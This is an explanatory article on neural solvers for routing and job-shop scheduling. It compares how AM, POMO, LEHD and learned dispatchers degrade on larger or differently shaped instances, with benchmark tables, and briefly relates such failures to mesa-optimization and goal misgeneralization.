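# What the failures of learned routing and scheduling solvers reveal about their internal heuristics

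## What is a learned routing or scheduling solver, and when is a problem out of distribution?

A learned routing or scheduling solver is a neural network trained to plan delivery routes or machine schedules. These are combinatorial optimization problems, which involve searching for the best arrangement among a finite but enormous number of candidates. Most of them are NP-hard, which in practice means that no known method finds the best answer to every large case in a reasonable time. Operators have therefore long relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that give a decent answer quickly. Experts wrote most of those rules by hand, whereas a learned solver gets its rule from training. *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (Ba, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counted 344 such methods for routing alone in papers from January 2015 to November 2025.

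These solvers often do well on problems like the ones they trained on and much worse on larger or differently shaped ones. Their failures are unusually easy to study because anyone can compute the quantity being optimized and the networks are small enough to analyze in detail. Researchers can therefore test what rule a network has learned and whether examining its internals would have revealed the problem in advance.

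### Tours, routes and schedules

The travelling salesman problem (TSP) is to find the shortest tour that visits every city in a given set once and returns to the start, given the distances between the cities. Formally, a solver looks for an ordering π of the n cities that minimizes c(π₁, π₂) + c(π₂, π₃) + … + c(πₙ, π₁), where c is the distance between two cities. A specific set of cities is called an instance. In most work on learned solvers, the cities are points in a unit square and c is the straight-line distance.

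The capacitated vehicle routing problem (CVRP) adds a depot, a demand for each customer and a limit on what the vehicle can carry. The vehicle leaves the depot, serves some customers, returns to reload and sets out again until it has served everyone once. The objective is to minimize the total length of the routes. *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2018) draws each demand at random from 1 to 9 and sets the capacity at 50 for 100 customers, so a typical instance needs at least ten routes. Later papers adopted this way of generating instances.

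Job shop scheduling concerns time rather than distance. *Learning to Dispatch for Job Shop Scheduling via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2020) describes each job as a fixed sequence of operations, each of which needs a particular machine for a known time. A machine handles one operation at a time and must finish it without interruption. The objective is to minimize the makespan, the time at which the last operation ends. For example, job A might need machine 1 for three hours and then machine 2 for two hours, while job B needs machine 1 for one hour and then machine 2 for four hours. The makespan is nine hours if A goes first on machine 1, but seven if B does.

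### The optimality gap

Researchers score a solver by its optimality gap, the percentage by which its solution costs more than the best known one:

gap = 100 × (cost of the solution − best known cost) / best known cost

Four cities lie on a line at 0, 1, −1.5 and 4. A traveller who starts at 0 and always goes to the nearest unvisited city goes first to 1. From there, −1.5 is 2.5 away and 4 is 3 away, so the traveller goes to −1.5, then to 4, and then home. The legs are 1, 2.5, 5.5 and 4, for a total of 13. The shortest tour goes to one end of the line, then to the other, and then home, for a total of 11. The gap between the two tours is 2/11, or 18%.

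On random instances this nearest-neighbour rule does somewhat worse. Ba and colleagues measured gaps of 24.7% for 100 evenly scattered cities, 25.0% for 1,000 and 23.9% for 10,000. Because the gap barely changes with the number of cities, the rule is a useful baseline. A learned solver whose gap exceeds 25% on such instances does worse than this one-line heuristic.

For the TSP, the best known cost usually comes from Concorde, an exact solver whose finished tours are provably the shortest. LKH-3 is a heuristic that improves a tour by repeatedly exchanging connections, and Kool and colleagues note that in practice it also finds optimal TSP tours. For the CVRP, the usual references are LKH-3 and Hybrid Genetic Search (HGS), which breeds better solutions from a population of earlier ones. Neither guarantees the optimum on the CVRP, so a solver can beat the reference and have a negative gap.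 *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Heavy Decoder* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) measured CVRP gaps against LKH-3 and reported gaps for HGS of −0.5% with 100 customers and −2.2% with 1,000. A solver 4.9% above LKH-3 at the larger size is therefore roughly 7% above HGS. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (Askari, Teymourian and colleagues, 2026) uses HGS as its reference, so its CVRP gaps are not directly comparable with those measured against LKH-3.

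The reason to accept a learned solver's optimality gap is its speed. In tests by Luo and colleagues, Concorde took 7.8 hours to solve 128 instances of 1,000 cities each, while their network took 1.6 minutes. The comparison is loose because Concorde ran on a single ordinary processor and the network ran on a graphics card.

### How a solver builds a tour

Most learned routing solvers add one city at a time. The Attention Model (AM) of Kool and colleagues set the pattern.

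The network first encodes each city by turning its two coordinates into a vector of 128 numbers, called an embedding, and passing the embeddings through three attention layers. In each layer, every city's vector takes in a weighted mixture of information from the other cities' vectors. Training determines how the weights depend on the two cities involved. After the three layers, a city's vector reflects its surroundings as well as its position.

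The network then scores each candidate city. It combines the average of all the embeddings with the embeddings of the current city and the first city, where the tour must end. One more attention step turns this into a query vector q. Each city j has a key vector kⱼ, and its score is uⱼ = 10 · tanh(q·kⱼ / √d), where d is the dimension of the vectors and the tanh keeps every score between −10 and 10. A mask then sets the scores of visited cities to minus infinity. The softmax formula, pⱼ = exp(uⱼ) / Σ exp(uᵢ), converts the scores to probabilities and gives masked cities a probability of zero. The solver chooses a city, moves there, and repeats the scoring until it has visited every city.

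The loop for the CVRP is the same, except that the query contains the vehicle's remaining capacity and the mask also rules out any customer whose demand exceeds it. Returning to the depot restores the full capacity.

The solver can decode greedily, always taking the most probable city and producing a single tour, or it can draw many tours at random from the probabilities and keep the shortest. For 100 cities, Kool and colleagues report that AM has a gap of 4.5% with greedy decoding and 2.3% for the best of 1,280 sampled tours, so a gap is hard to interpret without knowing the decoding method.

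The nearest-neighbour rule also fits this loop, with minus the distance as its score. On the four-city line, the rule picks −1.5 over 4 from the city at 1 because −1.5 is slightly closer, which leads to a leg of 5.5. A good learned score has to rank 4 higher at that point. A network's internal heuristic is whatever regularity governs its scores, whether or not anyone intended it.

### AM, POMO and LEHD

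AM's encoder does most of the computation. It runs once per instance, and the embeddings then stay fixed while the tour grows. Only the small decoder runs at every step.

AM learns by reinforcement learning, which requires no examples of good tours. During training, the network samples a tour for a random instance. Training then makes the choices in that tour more probable if the tour is shorter than a baseline length and less probable if it is longer. AM's baseline is the length of the tour that the best earlier version of the network builds greedily on the same instance.

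POMO (Policy Optimization with Multiple Optima) keeps AM's kind of network, usually with six encoder layers, but changes the training. Kwon, Choo and colleagues (2020) observed that a tour is a loop, so every city is an equally good place to start. A network that picks its own first city may still learn to favour some starts. POMO therefore builds tours from many different starting cities on each instance and uses their average length as the shared baseline. At test time it can build a greedy tour from every city, repeat this on eight flipped and rotated copies of the instance, and keep the best result. Kwon and colleagues reached a gap of 0.14% with 100 cities this way. Askari and colleagues, who allow the solver one greedy tour, measured 0.85%.

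LEHD (Light Encoder and Heavy Decoder) reverses the allocation, with one attention layer in the encoder and six in the decoder. At each step, the decoder takes the current city, the first city and the unvisited ones, and recomputes their vectors through all six layers. It leaves out the other visited cities, so the problem gets smaller after every choice.

Luo and colleagues trained LEHD by supervised learning on a million solved TSP instances of 100 cities, with tours from Concorde, and a million solved CVRP instances, with routes from HGS. Any stretch of an optimal tour is the shortest path between its two ends through the cities in between. Training can therefore take a stretch of random length, from four cities up to the whole tour, in either direction, and teach the network to reproduce the next city at each point. This way, training covers problems of many sizes even though every training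 instance has 100 cities. Reinforcement learning would have been impractical because running the heavy decoder through whole tours takes too much memory and computation.

AM and POMO thus differ from LEHD in both training signal and architecture, so simply comparing their behaviour with LEHD's does not show which of these two factors causes any difference.

Scheduling solvers use a similar loop. Zhang, Song and colleagues represent an instance as a graph whose nodes are operations. Arrows give the order within each job, and links join operations that need the same machine. At each step a graph neural network scores the next unscheduled operation of every job, and the solver schedules the chosen operation as early as its machine allows. Training penalizes each step by the amount it raises a lower bound on the makespan. These penalties add up to the final makespan minus the initial bound. No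 decision can change the initial bound, so minimizing the total penalty also minimizes the makespan. The hand-written counterpart is a dispatching rule such as "shortest processing time first", which happens to find the seven-hour schedule in the two-job example.

### Size shift and distribution shift

All of these networks accept instances of any size, and the mask guarantees a valid tour, so an unfamiliar instance triggers no error. The solver still returns a complete tour, but it may be long.

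An instance is out of distribution for a solver if it comes from a different distribution than the training instances. In a size shift, it has more or fewer cities, jobs or machines than the training instances. A common test is to run a network trained on 100 cities on 200, 500 or 1,000. Zhang, Song and colleagues trained on scheduling instances of up to 30 jobs and 20 machines, then tested on 50 and 100 jobs with 20 machines. In routing, a size shift can also change the spacing between cities. With 100 random cities in a unit square, a city's nearest neighbour is about 0.05 away, but with 1,000 cities it is about 0.016 away.

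A distribution shift changes how city locations are sampled, though the number of cities may stay the same. Training instances usually place cities uniformly at random in a square. Kool and colleagues chose this distribution because it is neither easy nor artificially hard and allows comparison with earlier solvers. *Learning Generalizable Models for Vehicle Routing Problems via Knowledge Distillation* (2022) specifies exactly how to generate instances from the alternative distributions.

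| Shape | How the cities are placed |
|---|---|
| Uniform | Independently, anywhere in the unit square |
| Clustered | Around three random centres, with a standard deviation of 0.07 |
| Mixed | Half uniform, half around one centre |
| Explosion | Uniform, then cities within 0.3 of a random point move outward and leave a hole |
| Implosion | Uniform, then cities within 0.3 of a random point contract into a smaller circle |
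| Expansion | Uniform, then cities within 0.3 of a random line move away from it |
| Grid | Uniform, then cities inside a box of side 0.3 line up in rows and columns |

Some of these shapes are closer to uniform than others. The grid box covers 9% of the square and the implosion circle at most 28%, so most cities stay where they were, whereas a clustered instance rearranges all of them. A small gap on grid instances is therefore weak evidence that a solver copes with new layouts. *Combinatorial Optimization with Policy Adaptation using Latent Space Search* (2023) varies the degree of shift by applying nine operations of this kind, including explosion and implosion, at increasing strength.

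Many tests change both size and layout. Askari and colleagues train on instances of 100 uniformly distributed cities and test on all seven shapes at sizes from 20 to 1,000. Public collections such as TSPLIB and CVRPLIB, which include instances from real applications, also vary in both, so a poor result on them does not show which change caused it. Ba and colleagues warn that some solvers in published tables do well at several sizes because a separate network was trained for each one, so nothing in the test was out of distribution.

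An out-of-distribution problem can also be easy. A child can solve the four-city line, but it is far outside the training distribution of a network trained on problems with 100 uniformly distributed cities.

### What "learned optimizer" means

AM, POMO and LEHD are trained networks that output solutions to optimization problems, so in one sense they are learned optimizers. "Solver" is less ambiguous, because machine-learning researchers also use "learned optimizer" for a trained rule that replaces gradient descent in updating another network's weights.

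In AI safety, "learned optimizer" can also mean a mesa-optimizer, a network that itself searches through possible actions or plans for ones that serve a goal represented inside it. A routing solver need not be one. It could score cities by a fixed geometric pattern, never compare two routes, and still produce short tours on the instances it trained on. This difference affects whether a routing failure can count as goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in new conditions.

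### Tools for looking inside

A linear probe is a very simple model, essentially a weighted sum, that researchers train to read one fact from a network's internal activations, such as the distance from the current city to a candidate. *Probing Neural Combinatorial Optimization Models* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applies probes to AM, POMO and LEHD. Because a probe is so simple, its success shows that the network has encoded the fact, but not whether the network uses it.

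Ablation removes part of a network's activations and measures what changes. Askari and colleagues replace an embedding, such as that of the current city, with its average over many instances and record how far the probability of the network's original choice falls. A large fall suggests that the choice depended on that embedding, although some of the fall may occur because the average vector is unlike those the network normally handles.

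Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another input or position instead of an average. For example, Askari and colleagues replace the embedding of the tour's first city with that of a city already visited. Nothing else changes, so any difference in the rest of the route comes from the replacement.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to reconstruct a solver's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers look at which cities or instances activate a feature and try to name what it responds to, such as cities on the outer edge of the map. This name is an interpretation, and testing whether the solver's choices depend on the feature requires an intervention such as ablation.

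## How much worse do routing solvers get on larger or differently shaped problems?

In September 2026, Askari and colleagues ran AM, POMO and LEHD on the same test instances. Each network had trained only on instances of 100 uniformly scattered cities, and each built one greedy tour per test instance. The table gives the optimality gaps in per cent, measured against Concorde's tours.

| Solver | 20 uniform | 100 uniform | 200 uniform | 500 uniform | 1,000 uniform | 100 clustered | 1,000 clustered |
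|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMO | 5.3 | 0.85 | 4.2 | 34.0 | 51.8 | 7.0 | 66.4 |
| AM | 8.2 | 4.35 | 8.2 | 21.0 | 34.8 | 41.4 | 75.5 |
| LEHD | 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 9.6 |

From 100 to 1,000 uniformly distributed cities, POMO's gap grows from 0.85% to 51.8%, AM's from 4.35% to 34.8% and LEHD's from 0.57% to 3.2%. The nearest-neighbour rule stays near 25% at all these sizes. POMO is worse than this rule at 500 cities, and AM is worse at 1,000. POMO has a much smaller gap than AM at 100 cities but a larger one at 1,000, so accuracy at the training size is a poor guide to which of the two holds up better on large instances.

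A shortest tour in the plane never crosses itself, because replacing two crossing legs with two that don't cross always shortens the tour. Askari and colleagues counted an average of 0.06 crossings in POMO's tours of 100 uniform cities and 156 in its tours of 1,000. AM's tours of 1,000 cities had only 12 crossings but were still 35% too long, so a low crossing count doesn't mean a tour is close to the shortest.

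Rearranging the cities can widen a solver's gap even when their number stays at 100. Clustering raises POMO's gap to 7.0% and AM's to 41.4%, which is larger than AM's gap on 1,000 uniform cities. The grid and implosion shapes, which leave most cities where they were, change no solver's gap by more than 0.2 percentage points at this size. LEHD's gap is largest on the expansion shape, at 5.2%, but only 1.5% on clustered cities, so a layout that is hard for one solver can be fairly easy for another.

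### Small instances and delivery routes

Learned solvers can also do worse on smaller problems. POMO's gap is 0.87% on 50 uniformly distributed cities but 5.3% on 20, although a 20-city problem is trivial for an exact solver.

The solvers do badly at this size partly because they are sensitive to the map's orientation. Rotating a map does not change which tour is shortest, so an ideal solver would do equally well at any angle. Askari and colleagues tested each instance at six angles and recorded the difference between the best and worst gaps. With 20 uniformly distributed cities, the difference averaged 16 percentage points for POMO, 27 for AM and 3 for LEHD. At the training size of 100 cities, it was 1.7, 4.8 and 1.0 points. Rotating a square map by 60 degrees pushes its corners outside the original square, so unfamiliar coordinates may account for some of the difference.

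The gaps change more in the CVRP. POMO's gap is 3.0% on 100 uniform customers, 66% on 20 and 302% on 1,000, where its routes are four times as long as those from HGS. AM's gap is 7.7% on 100, 12.7% on 20 and 64% on 1,000. LEHD's gap of 4.2% at the training size is slightly worse than POMO's, but it stays between 3.3% and 5.7% at every size from 20 to 1,000 when customers are uniformly scattered. With clustered customers, LEHD's gap roughly doubles, from 5% at 100 to 10.8% at 1,000.

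### What greedy decoding leaves out

All these figures describe a network's single unaided attempt. They suit a study of internal heuristics, because repeated attempts can hide a network's mistakes, but they understate how good a solution a user could get. At 100 cities, sampling roughly halves AM's gap, and POMO's usual practice of using multiple starts and copies of the map cuts its gap by more than four fifths.

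LEHD's search procedure, random re-construct, picks a random stretch of a finished tour, has the network rebuild it and keeps the new version if it is shorter. When Ba and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds of it on uniform instances, LEHD's gap fell from 0.58% to 0.002% at 100 cities and from 3.1% to 0.73% at 1,000. L2C-Insert, a learned solver that can insert a city anywhere in the partial tour instead of only at the end, gained more from repeatedly removing and reinserting cities. Its gap fell from 4.8% to 0.49% at 1,000 cities and from 7.8% to 2.1% at 10,000.

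This takes away most of the speed that made the networks attractive. On the 1,000-city test set, LEHD's running time rose from 1.6 minutes to 7.5 hours, while LKH-3 took 5.7 minutes to produce the reference tours, which were better.

Search also helps less when the network's own proposals are poor. Askari and colleagues argue that multiple starts partly offset POMO's rigid way of building tours, but add too little flexibility to keep it from falling further behind greedy LEHD as instances grow. Ba and colleagues found that 1,000 rounds of reconstruction cut LEHD's average gap from 20% to 11% on irregular benchmark instances with 1,000 to 10,000 cities. The remaining gap is still about fifteen times as large as the one the same procedure leaves on instances with 1,000 uniformly distributed cities.

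### Twelve kinds of shift at one size

Tests on larger instances change several things at once. *MixRoute* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) keeps the size at 100 and varies the other features of the problem. Its benchmark contains 179 test sets of 128 instances each for the TSP, the CVRP and a version of the CVRP with time windows, in which the vehicle must reach each customer within a set interval. Nine of the 12 kinds of shift arrange the customers in different layouts, such as rings, stripes and clusters. The other three change the customers' demands, the vehicle's capacity or the time windows.

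MixRoute itself is POMO with a different normalization layer, the part of each encoder layer that rescales activations to a standard average and spread. POMO uses instance normalization (IN), which computes the average and spread across the cities of one instance. Layer normalization (LN) computes them across the numbers in one city's vector, and batch normalization (BN) across a whole batch of instances. MixRoute computes all three and blends them:

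MixNorm(x) = (1 − α)·x + α·(g₁·IN(x) + g₂·LN(x) + g₃·BN(x))

The weights g₁, g₂ and g₃ add up to one. A small gate sets them separately for each city, using that city's vector and the average vector over all cities. Training determines the gate and α. Like POMO, the network is trained only on uniform instances.

| Test, all with 100 cities or customers | POMO gap (%) | MixRoute gap (%) |
|---|---|---|
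| TSP, average over uniform and nine other layouts | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| CVRP, average over uniform and 11 shifts | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| CVRP, customers on a thin ring | 43.3 | −3.3 |
| CVRP, two narrow stripes, one with 75% of customers | 50.6 | 1.6 |
| CVRP, altered vehicle capacity | 8.3 | 3.4 |
| CVRP with time windows, altered window width | 7.7 | 12.6 |

The TSP and CVRP gaps are relative to LKH-3, and the time-window gaps are relative to HGS.

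POMO's average gaps are low because most of these layouts barely affect its performance. On CVRP instances with holes or dense spots, it matches LKH-3. It fails mainly on a few extreme layouts, and modest changes to those layouts remove most of the gap. On the two stripes, POMO's gap drops from 50.6% to 7.1% when each stripe holds half the customers, and to 2.0% when the stripes are wider but still unbalanced. On a thick ring, POMO beats LKH-3 by 0.5%. An evaluation that included only the milder versions would have missed both failures, which occurred even though POMO built a solution from every starting customer, as it usually does.

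Much of MixRoute's benefit seems to come from no longer relying on instance normalization alone, although Yi and colleagues attribute it to the mixing itself. In their comparison across the 11 CVRP shifts, POMO averages 3.17% with instance normalization, 1.76% with layer normalization, 1.41% with no normalization, 1.06% with batch normalization and 0.88% with the full mixture. Switching to batch normalization alone therefore achieves over nine tenths of the mixture's improvement.

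MixRoute does worse than POMO when the width of the time windows changes. It does better than POMO on CVRPLIB, whose instances vary in layout and range from 15 to 1,000 customers, but its average gap to the best known solutions is still large, at 7.9% compared with POMO's 11.8%. Some networks trained on the relevant shift also outperform MixRoute. When the capacity changes, a version of LEHD trained on varied capacities and time windows has a gap of 1.7%, half of MixRoute's. On clustered TSP instances, a POMO network trained to imitate several networks, each specialized in one layout (distillation), has a gap of 1.1%, compared with 2.1% for MixRoute.

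### Training on the map the solver will face

If unfamiliar instances are the problem, a solver should do best when its training instances closely resemble the ones it is tested on. Thyssens, Sentanoe and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *On Distributional Dependent Performance of Classical and Neural Routing Solvers*. They used fixed maps of 200, 500 or 10,000 locations, and drew each training and test instance as a random selection of 100 locations from the same map. A delivery company faces a similar problem when its regular customers order on different days.

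Thyssens and colleagues trained the solvers POMO, BQ, SGBS-EAS and NeuOpt this way. BQ recomputes the whole remaining problem at each step, much as LEHD does. SGBS-EAS adds a guided search to POMO and adjusts the network to each test instance, while NeuOpt improves a complete tour by exchanging connections. Each solver had the same time limit per instance as LKH-3 and HGS, and the limits ranged from 0.7 to 50 seconds. POMO and BQ finish early, so the researchers used the remaining time to run simulated annealing, a simple local search.

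On the CVRP, learned solvers beat HGS on one of seven test sets. That set's map had 10,000 locations, with half the customers in clusters and half scattered at random, and every customer had the same demand. POMO's routes were 2.6% shorter than HGS's at the shortest limit and 3.9% shorter at the longest. SGBS-EAS beat HGS at every limit, by up to 4.2%, and NeuOpt beat it only at the longest, by 2.0%. On the other six sets, HGS beat every learned solver at every limit. On the TSP, BQ was the only learned solver to beat LKH-3, by 0.01% on one set at the shortest limit.

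The margin over HGS is surprisingly large and needs an independent check. Ba and colleagues found that HGS, given a third of a second per customer, was only 0.29% above the best known solutions on benchmark instances with fewer than 1,000 customers. It would be odd for HGS to miss by 4% on 100 customers with 50 seconds. LKH-3, which works quite differently, also finished within 0.6% of HGS on that set at every time limit.

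Training on instances that more closely matched the test map did not always help, either. Thyssens and colleagues compared map-specific training of POMO, SGBS-EAS and NeuOpt with training on fresh instances from the general distribution behind each map. With 10 seconds per instance, map-specific training improved SGBS-EAS's results on three of four CVRP sets but worsened NeuOpt's on three of the four. On uniform TSP instances, POMO's gap was 1.2% with map-specific training and 0.14% without it. A uniform map has little structure to learn, so training repeatedly on the same locations may only reduce the variety of the data.

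Even a solver whose training data matches the problems it faces may lose that match as the problems change. Pei, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Keep Rehearsing and Refining*, examined six months of delivery records from five cities and found that the layout of customers in a delivery region tended to differ more between days that were further apart. The number of customers also changed over time. Retraining a network on each new pattern can make it worse on older patterns that later return.

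### Where the best solvers stand on large instances

Ba and colleagues' February 2026 survey includes the broadest test of current solvers. They collected 228 TSP and 110 CVRP instances from public benchmarks, including national maps and circuit-design problems, with up to 100,000 cities or customers. The learned solvers were trained on uniform instances. Solvers that build a tour from scratch did so greedily, and those that improve an existing tour ran for the maximum number of rounds in their original settings. The table gives the average TSP gaps in per cent.

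| Method | Under 1,000 cities | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | Solved in the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LKH-3 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 50 of 50 |
| Nearest neighbour | 25.3 | 26.7 | 25.0 | 50 of 50 |
| Random insertion | 10.6 | 15.3 | 16.4 | 50 of 50 |
| LEHD, greedy | 4.9 | 20.1 | 49.4 | 11 of 50 |
| LEHD with search | 1.7 | 10.9 | 24.0 | 9 of 50 |
| L2R, greedy | 5.9 | 9.2 | 8.5 | 50 of 50 |
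| DRHG | 0.1 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 50 of 50 |

Random insertion takes the cities in random order and puts each one where it lengthens the tour least. It is almost as simple as the nearest-neighbour rule but beats greedy LEHD on every group of instances with more than 1,000 cities. LEHD's averages also understate how badly it does, because they cover only the instances it solved. Ba and colleagues counted an instance as unsolved if the solver ran out of memory, took more than ten hours or produced a tour more than twice as long as the best known one.

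L2R and DRHG degrade much less. L2R builds a tour greedily but considers only nearby candidates at each step. DRHG repeatedly removes part of a tour and rebuilds it, treating each remaining stretch as a single unit. On the largest group, DRHG had a 4.5% gap but took an average of 50 minutes per instance, while LKH-3 took about four hours. On instances with 1,000 to 10,000 cities, LKH-3 was both faster and more accurate than DRHG.

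A learned CVRP solver can look better than classical methods if it is compared only with HGS. On six instances with more than 10,000 customers, SIL, which trains on its own improved solutions, had an average gap of 7.4% with search, compared with 7.9% for HGS. AILS-II, a classical method that papers on learned solvers rarely include, had a gap of 1.6%. On instances with fewer than 1,000 customers, SIL had a gap of 21%, about the same as the nearest-neighbour rule.

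A later paper, *Size Generalization for Diffusion Routing Solvers* (Davidovitch, Meirom and colleagues, October 2026), adapts solvers that start with random noise and gradually turn it into a solution. These networks usually learn from optimal solutions, which are hard to obtain for large instances, and they fail outside their training sizes. The paper's method, ResizeCO, continues the training on large instances by reinforcement learning, with route length as the only signal, and adds a fast search that exchanges connections. On TSP and CVRP instances with up to 10,000 nodes, it offers a better trade-off between solution quality and running time than other learned solvers, and it sets a new state of the art at short running times. Because ResizeCO trains on large instances, these results do not show that a network trained only on small ones would work on large ones.

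### How general the degradation is

Every learned solver with results in these comparisons gets clearly worse under at least one shift, whether it appends cities, inserts them, improves finished tours or starts from noise. The size of the loss depends heavily on the solver and the shift, ranging from nothing measurable for LEHD on 1,000 uniform CVRP customers to routes four times too long. Nearly all the figures are averages over ordinary random or benchmark instances, and adversarial changes could produce larger losses.

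Several design choices are associated with smaller drops in performance. *SPACE* (2026) lists four responses to poor performance at large sizes: training on varied sizes, narrowing the set of candidate cities, giving the network distances directly, and using a heavy decoder like LEHD's. The benchmark results suggest that a heavy decoder is enough for moderate shifts but not for extreme ones. LEHD and BQ both use one, and both have gaps of about 50% on the few TSP instances above 10,000 cities that they solve. By contrast, Ba and colleagues note that all the learned solvers that finished every TSP instance narrow their search in some way. However, concentrating on nearby cities can trap a solver in a tour that is good locally but poor overall.

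Varied training data also helps, as with the networks trained on clusters or different capacities. Retraining on clustered cities improves both POMO and LEHD on problems with 1,000 uniformly distributed cities. These retraining results and the normalization experiments are stronger evidence than comparisons between named solvers because each experiment changes only one thing. LEHD, L2R and DRHG each differ from POMO in several ways, so their better results cannot show how much any single choice contributes.

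## Do scheduling solvers fail in the same way?

Learned scheduling solvers get worse on some problems that differ from their training data, but less consistently than routing solvers do. The routing solvers POMO and AM lose accuracy steadily as instances grow beyond their training size, whereas a scheduling solver often has a smaller gap on large instances than on those it trained on. Part of the reason is that adding jobs can make a scheduling problem easier. In tests that account for this, some solvers handle many more jobs with almost no loss, while others do badly. Changes in the work, such as different job routes or sudden bursts of traffic on a computer system, can also erase a learned policy's advantage over simple rules.

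### How a dispatcher builds a schedule

Later papers often use the 2020 dispatcher by Zhang, Song and colleagues as a baseline. The dispatcher's inputs for each operation are whether it is already scheduled and the earliest time it could finish. For an unscheduled operation, this time is estimated as the earliest finishing time of the job's previous operation plus the operation's own processing time. The estimate ignores time spent waiting for machines.

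A graph neural network updates each operation's vector twice, each time adding information from neighbouring operations. A small network then scores each available operation using that operation's vector and the average of all the vectors. In tests, the dispatcher always picks the operation with the highest score. It can place that operation in a gap before operations it has already scheduled on the same machine.

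In the two-job example used earlier, job A needs machine 1 for three hours and then machine 2 for two, while job B needs machine 1 for one hour and then machine 2 for four. Each job takes five hours on its own, so the lower bound on the makespan starts at five. If the dispatcher begins with B, the bound stays at five. Scheduling A on machine 1 next delays A by an hour and raises the bound to six. A then has to wait for machine 2, which raises the bound to seven, the final makespan. The training penalties therefore add up to two. If the dispatcher begins with A instead, the makespan is at least nine and the penalties add up to at least four.

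### Gaps on the Taillard benchmark

The usual test for job shop solvers is a set of 80 random instances that Éric Taillard published in 1993. It has ten instances at each of eight sizes, from 15 jobs on 15 machines to 100 jobs on 20 machines (100 × 20). Every job visits every machine once, in a random order, and processing times range from 1 to 99.

Zhang, Song and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of the five smaller sizes and ran two of these policies on the three larger sizes. They also tested four hand-written rules. Of these, "most operations remaining", which picks the job with the most operations left, was the best at every size but one. The table gives gaps to the best known schedules, ordered by jobs per machine.

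| Jobs × machines | Jobs per machine | Policy trained on | Dispatcher gap (%) | Most operations remaining, gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 1.0 | 15 × 15 | 26.0 | 45.0 |
| 20 × 20 | 1.0 | 20 × 20 | 31.6 | 42.8 |
| 20 × 15 | 1.3 | 20 × 15 | 30.0 | 47.7 |
| 30 × 20 | 1.5 | 30 × 20 | 33.6 | 48.2 |
| 30 × 15 | 2.0 | 30 × 15 | 33.0 | 45.6 |
| 50 × 20 | 2.5 | 30 × 20 | 26.5 | 37.9 |
| 50 × 15 | 3.3 | 30 × 20 | 22.4 | 30.1 |
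| 100 × 20 | 5.0 | 30 × 20 | 13.6 | 20.2 |

The dispatcher's gap falls from 33.6% on 30 × 20 to 22.4% on 50 × 15, although it never trained on an instance with 50 jobs. The policy trained on 20 × 20 has a similar gap on 50 × 15, at 23.7%. But the hand-written rule's gap also falls, from 48.2% to 30.1%, and that rule involves no training, so the lower gaps alone don't show that the learned policies generalize well.

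### Why more jobs can make scheduling easier

A schedule cannot be shorter than the total work of its busiest machine, or than its longest job. Taillard's processing times average 50, so in a 15 × 15 instance each machine and each job has about 750 units of work. The best known makespans average about 1,230, because machines spend much of their time waiting for jobs from other machines. In a 100 × 20 instance, each machine has about 5,000 units of work but each job has only about 1,000. The best known makespans average about 5,370, close to the machine load, because with so many jobs queued a machine nearly always has something to do. The order of the jobs therefore matters much less.

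*How the Landscape of Random Job Shop Scheduling Instances Depends on the Ratio…* (Streeter and Smith, 2011) proves that if the number of machines stays fixed while the number of jobs grows, even a schedule built in random order almost certainly comes within any chosen percentage of the optimum. This happens because many other operations usually separate two consecutive operations of the same job, so the first has almost always finished by the time a machine reaches the second.

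Among instances with between one seventh of a job and seven jobs per machine, randomly generated schedules were furthest from the lower bound at about one job per machine. An exact solver had the most trouble at about two jobs per machine, so the hardest ratio of jobs to machines depends on the method.

The proof covers only random instances, and the effect can be weaker elsewhere. On the Demirkol benchmark, whose processing times span a range twice as wide as Taillard's, the dispatcher's gap falls only from 39.5% on 30 × 20 instances to 36.2% on 50 × 15 instances.

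A falling gap is therefore weak evidence that a policy generalizes. A rising gap can also mislead, because the gap can grow with instance size even without a shift between training and test instances. When Zhang, Song and colleagues tested policies on new square instances of the same size as their training instances, the gap rose from 17.7% on 6 × 6 to 22.3% on 10 × 10, 26.7% on 15 × 15 and 29.0% on 20 × 20. Size and shape need separate tests, and each test needs a baseline on the same instances.

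The hand-written rule is a rough baseline of this kind. At 30 × 20, the dispatcher's gap is 30% smaller than the rule's. The same policy's gap is 26% smaller at 50 × 15 and 33% smaller at 100 × 20, so it keeps most of its advantage on larger instances. The policy trained on 20 × 20 has a gap only 18% smaller than the rule's at 100 × 20, which suggests that training on smaller instances does hurt performance somewhat.

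### One test set, several training sizes

A cleaner experiment keeps the test instances fixed and changes only the training. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Learning to Dispatch for Job Shop Scheduling* (van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang, 2024) does this with policies that learn offline, from recorded schedules instead of trial and error. For each of five training sizes, the researchers ran a conventional solver on 100 instances for up to an hour each. They then made a noisy copy of the data by adding random choices to about half of the schedules.

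They compared two training methods, both using a graph network like that of the 2020 dispatcher. The first, mQRDQN, learns to estimate the value of each available operation and picks the one with the highest estimate. The second, d-mSAC, also trains a separate network to make the choice. The table gives the average gaps for both methods and the 2020 dispatcher, which they retrained, on the same 100 × 20 instances over five training runs.

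| Trained on | 2020 dispatcher | mQRDQN, noisy data | d-mSAC, solver's schedules | d-mSAC, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 9.4 | 8.8 | 10.7 | 18.6 |
| 10 × 10 | 9.7 | 8.9 | 10.6 | 24.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 9.2 | 13.5 |
| 20 × 20 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.9 | 9.6 |
| 30 × 20 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 9.0 | 8.7 |

For mQRDQN, training on instances with 36 operations works about as well as training on instances with 600, even though the test instances have 2,000. On 50 × 20 instances, its gap is 21.7% after training on 6 × 6 and 21.2% after training on 30 × 20. With the same noisy data, the same change in training size reduces d-mSAC's gap from 41.3% to 21.7%.

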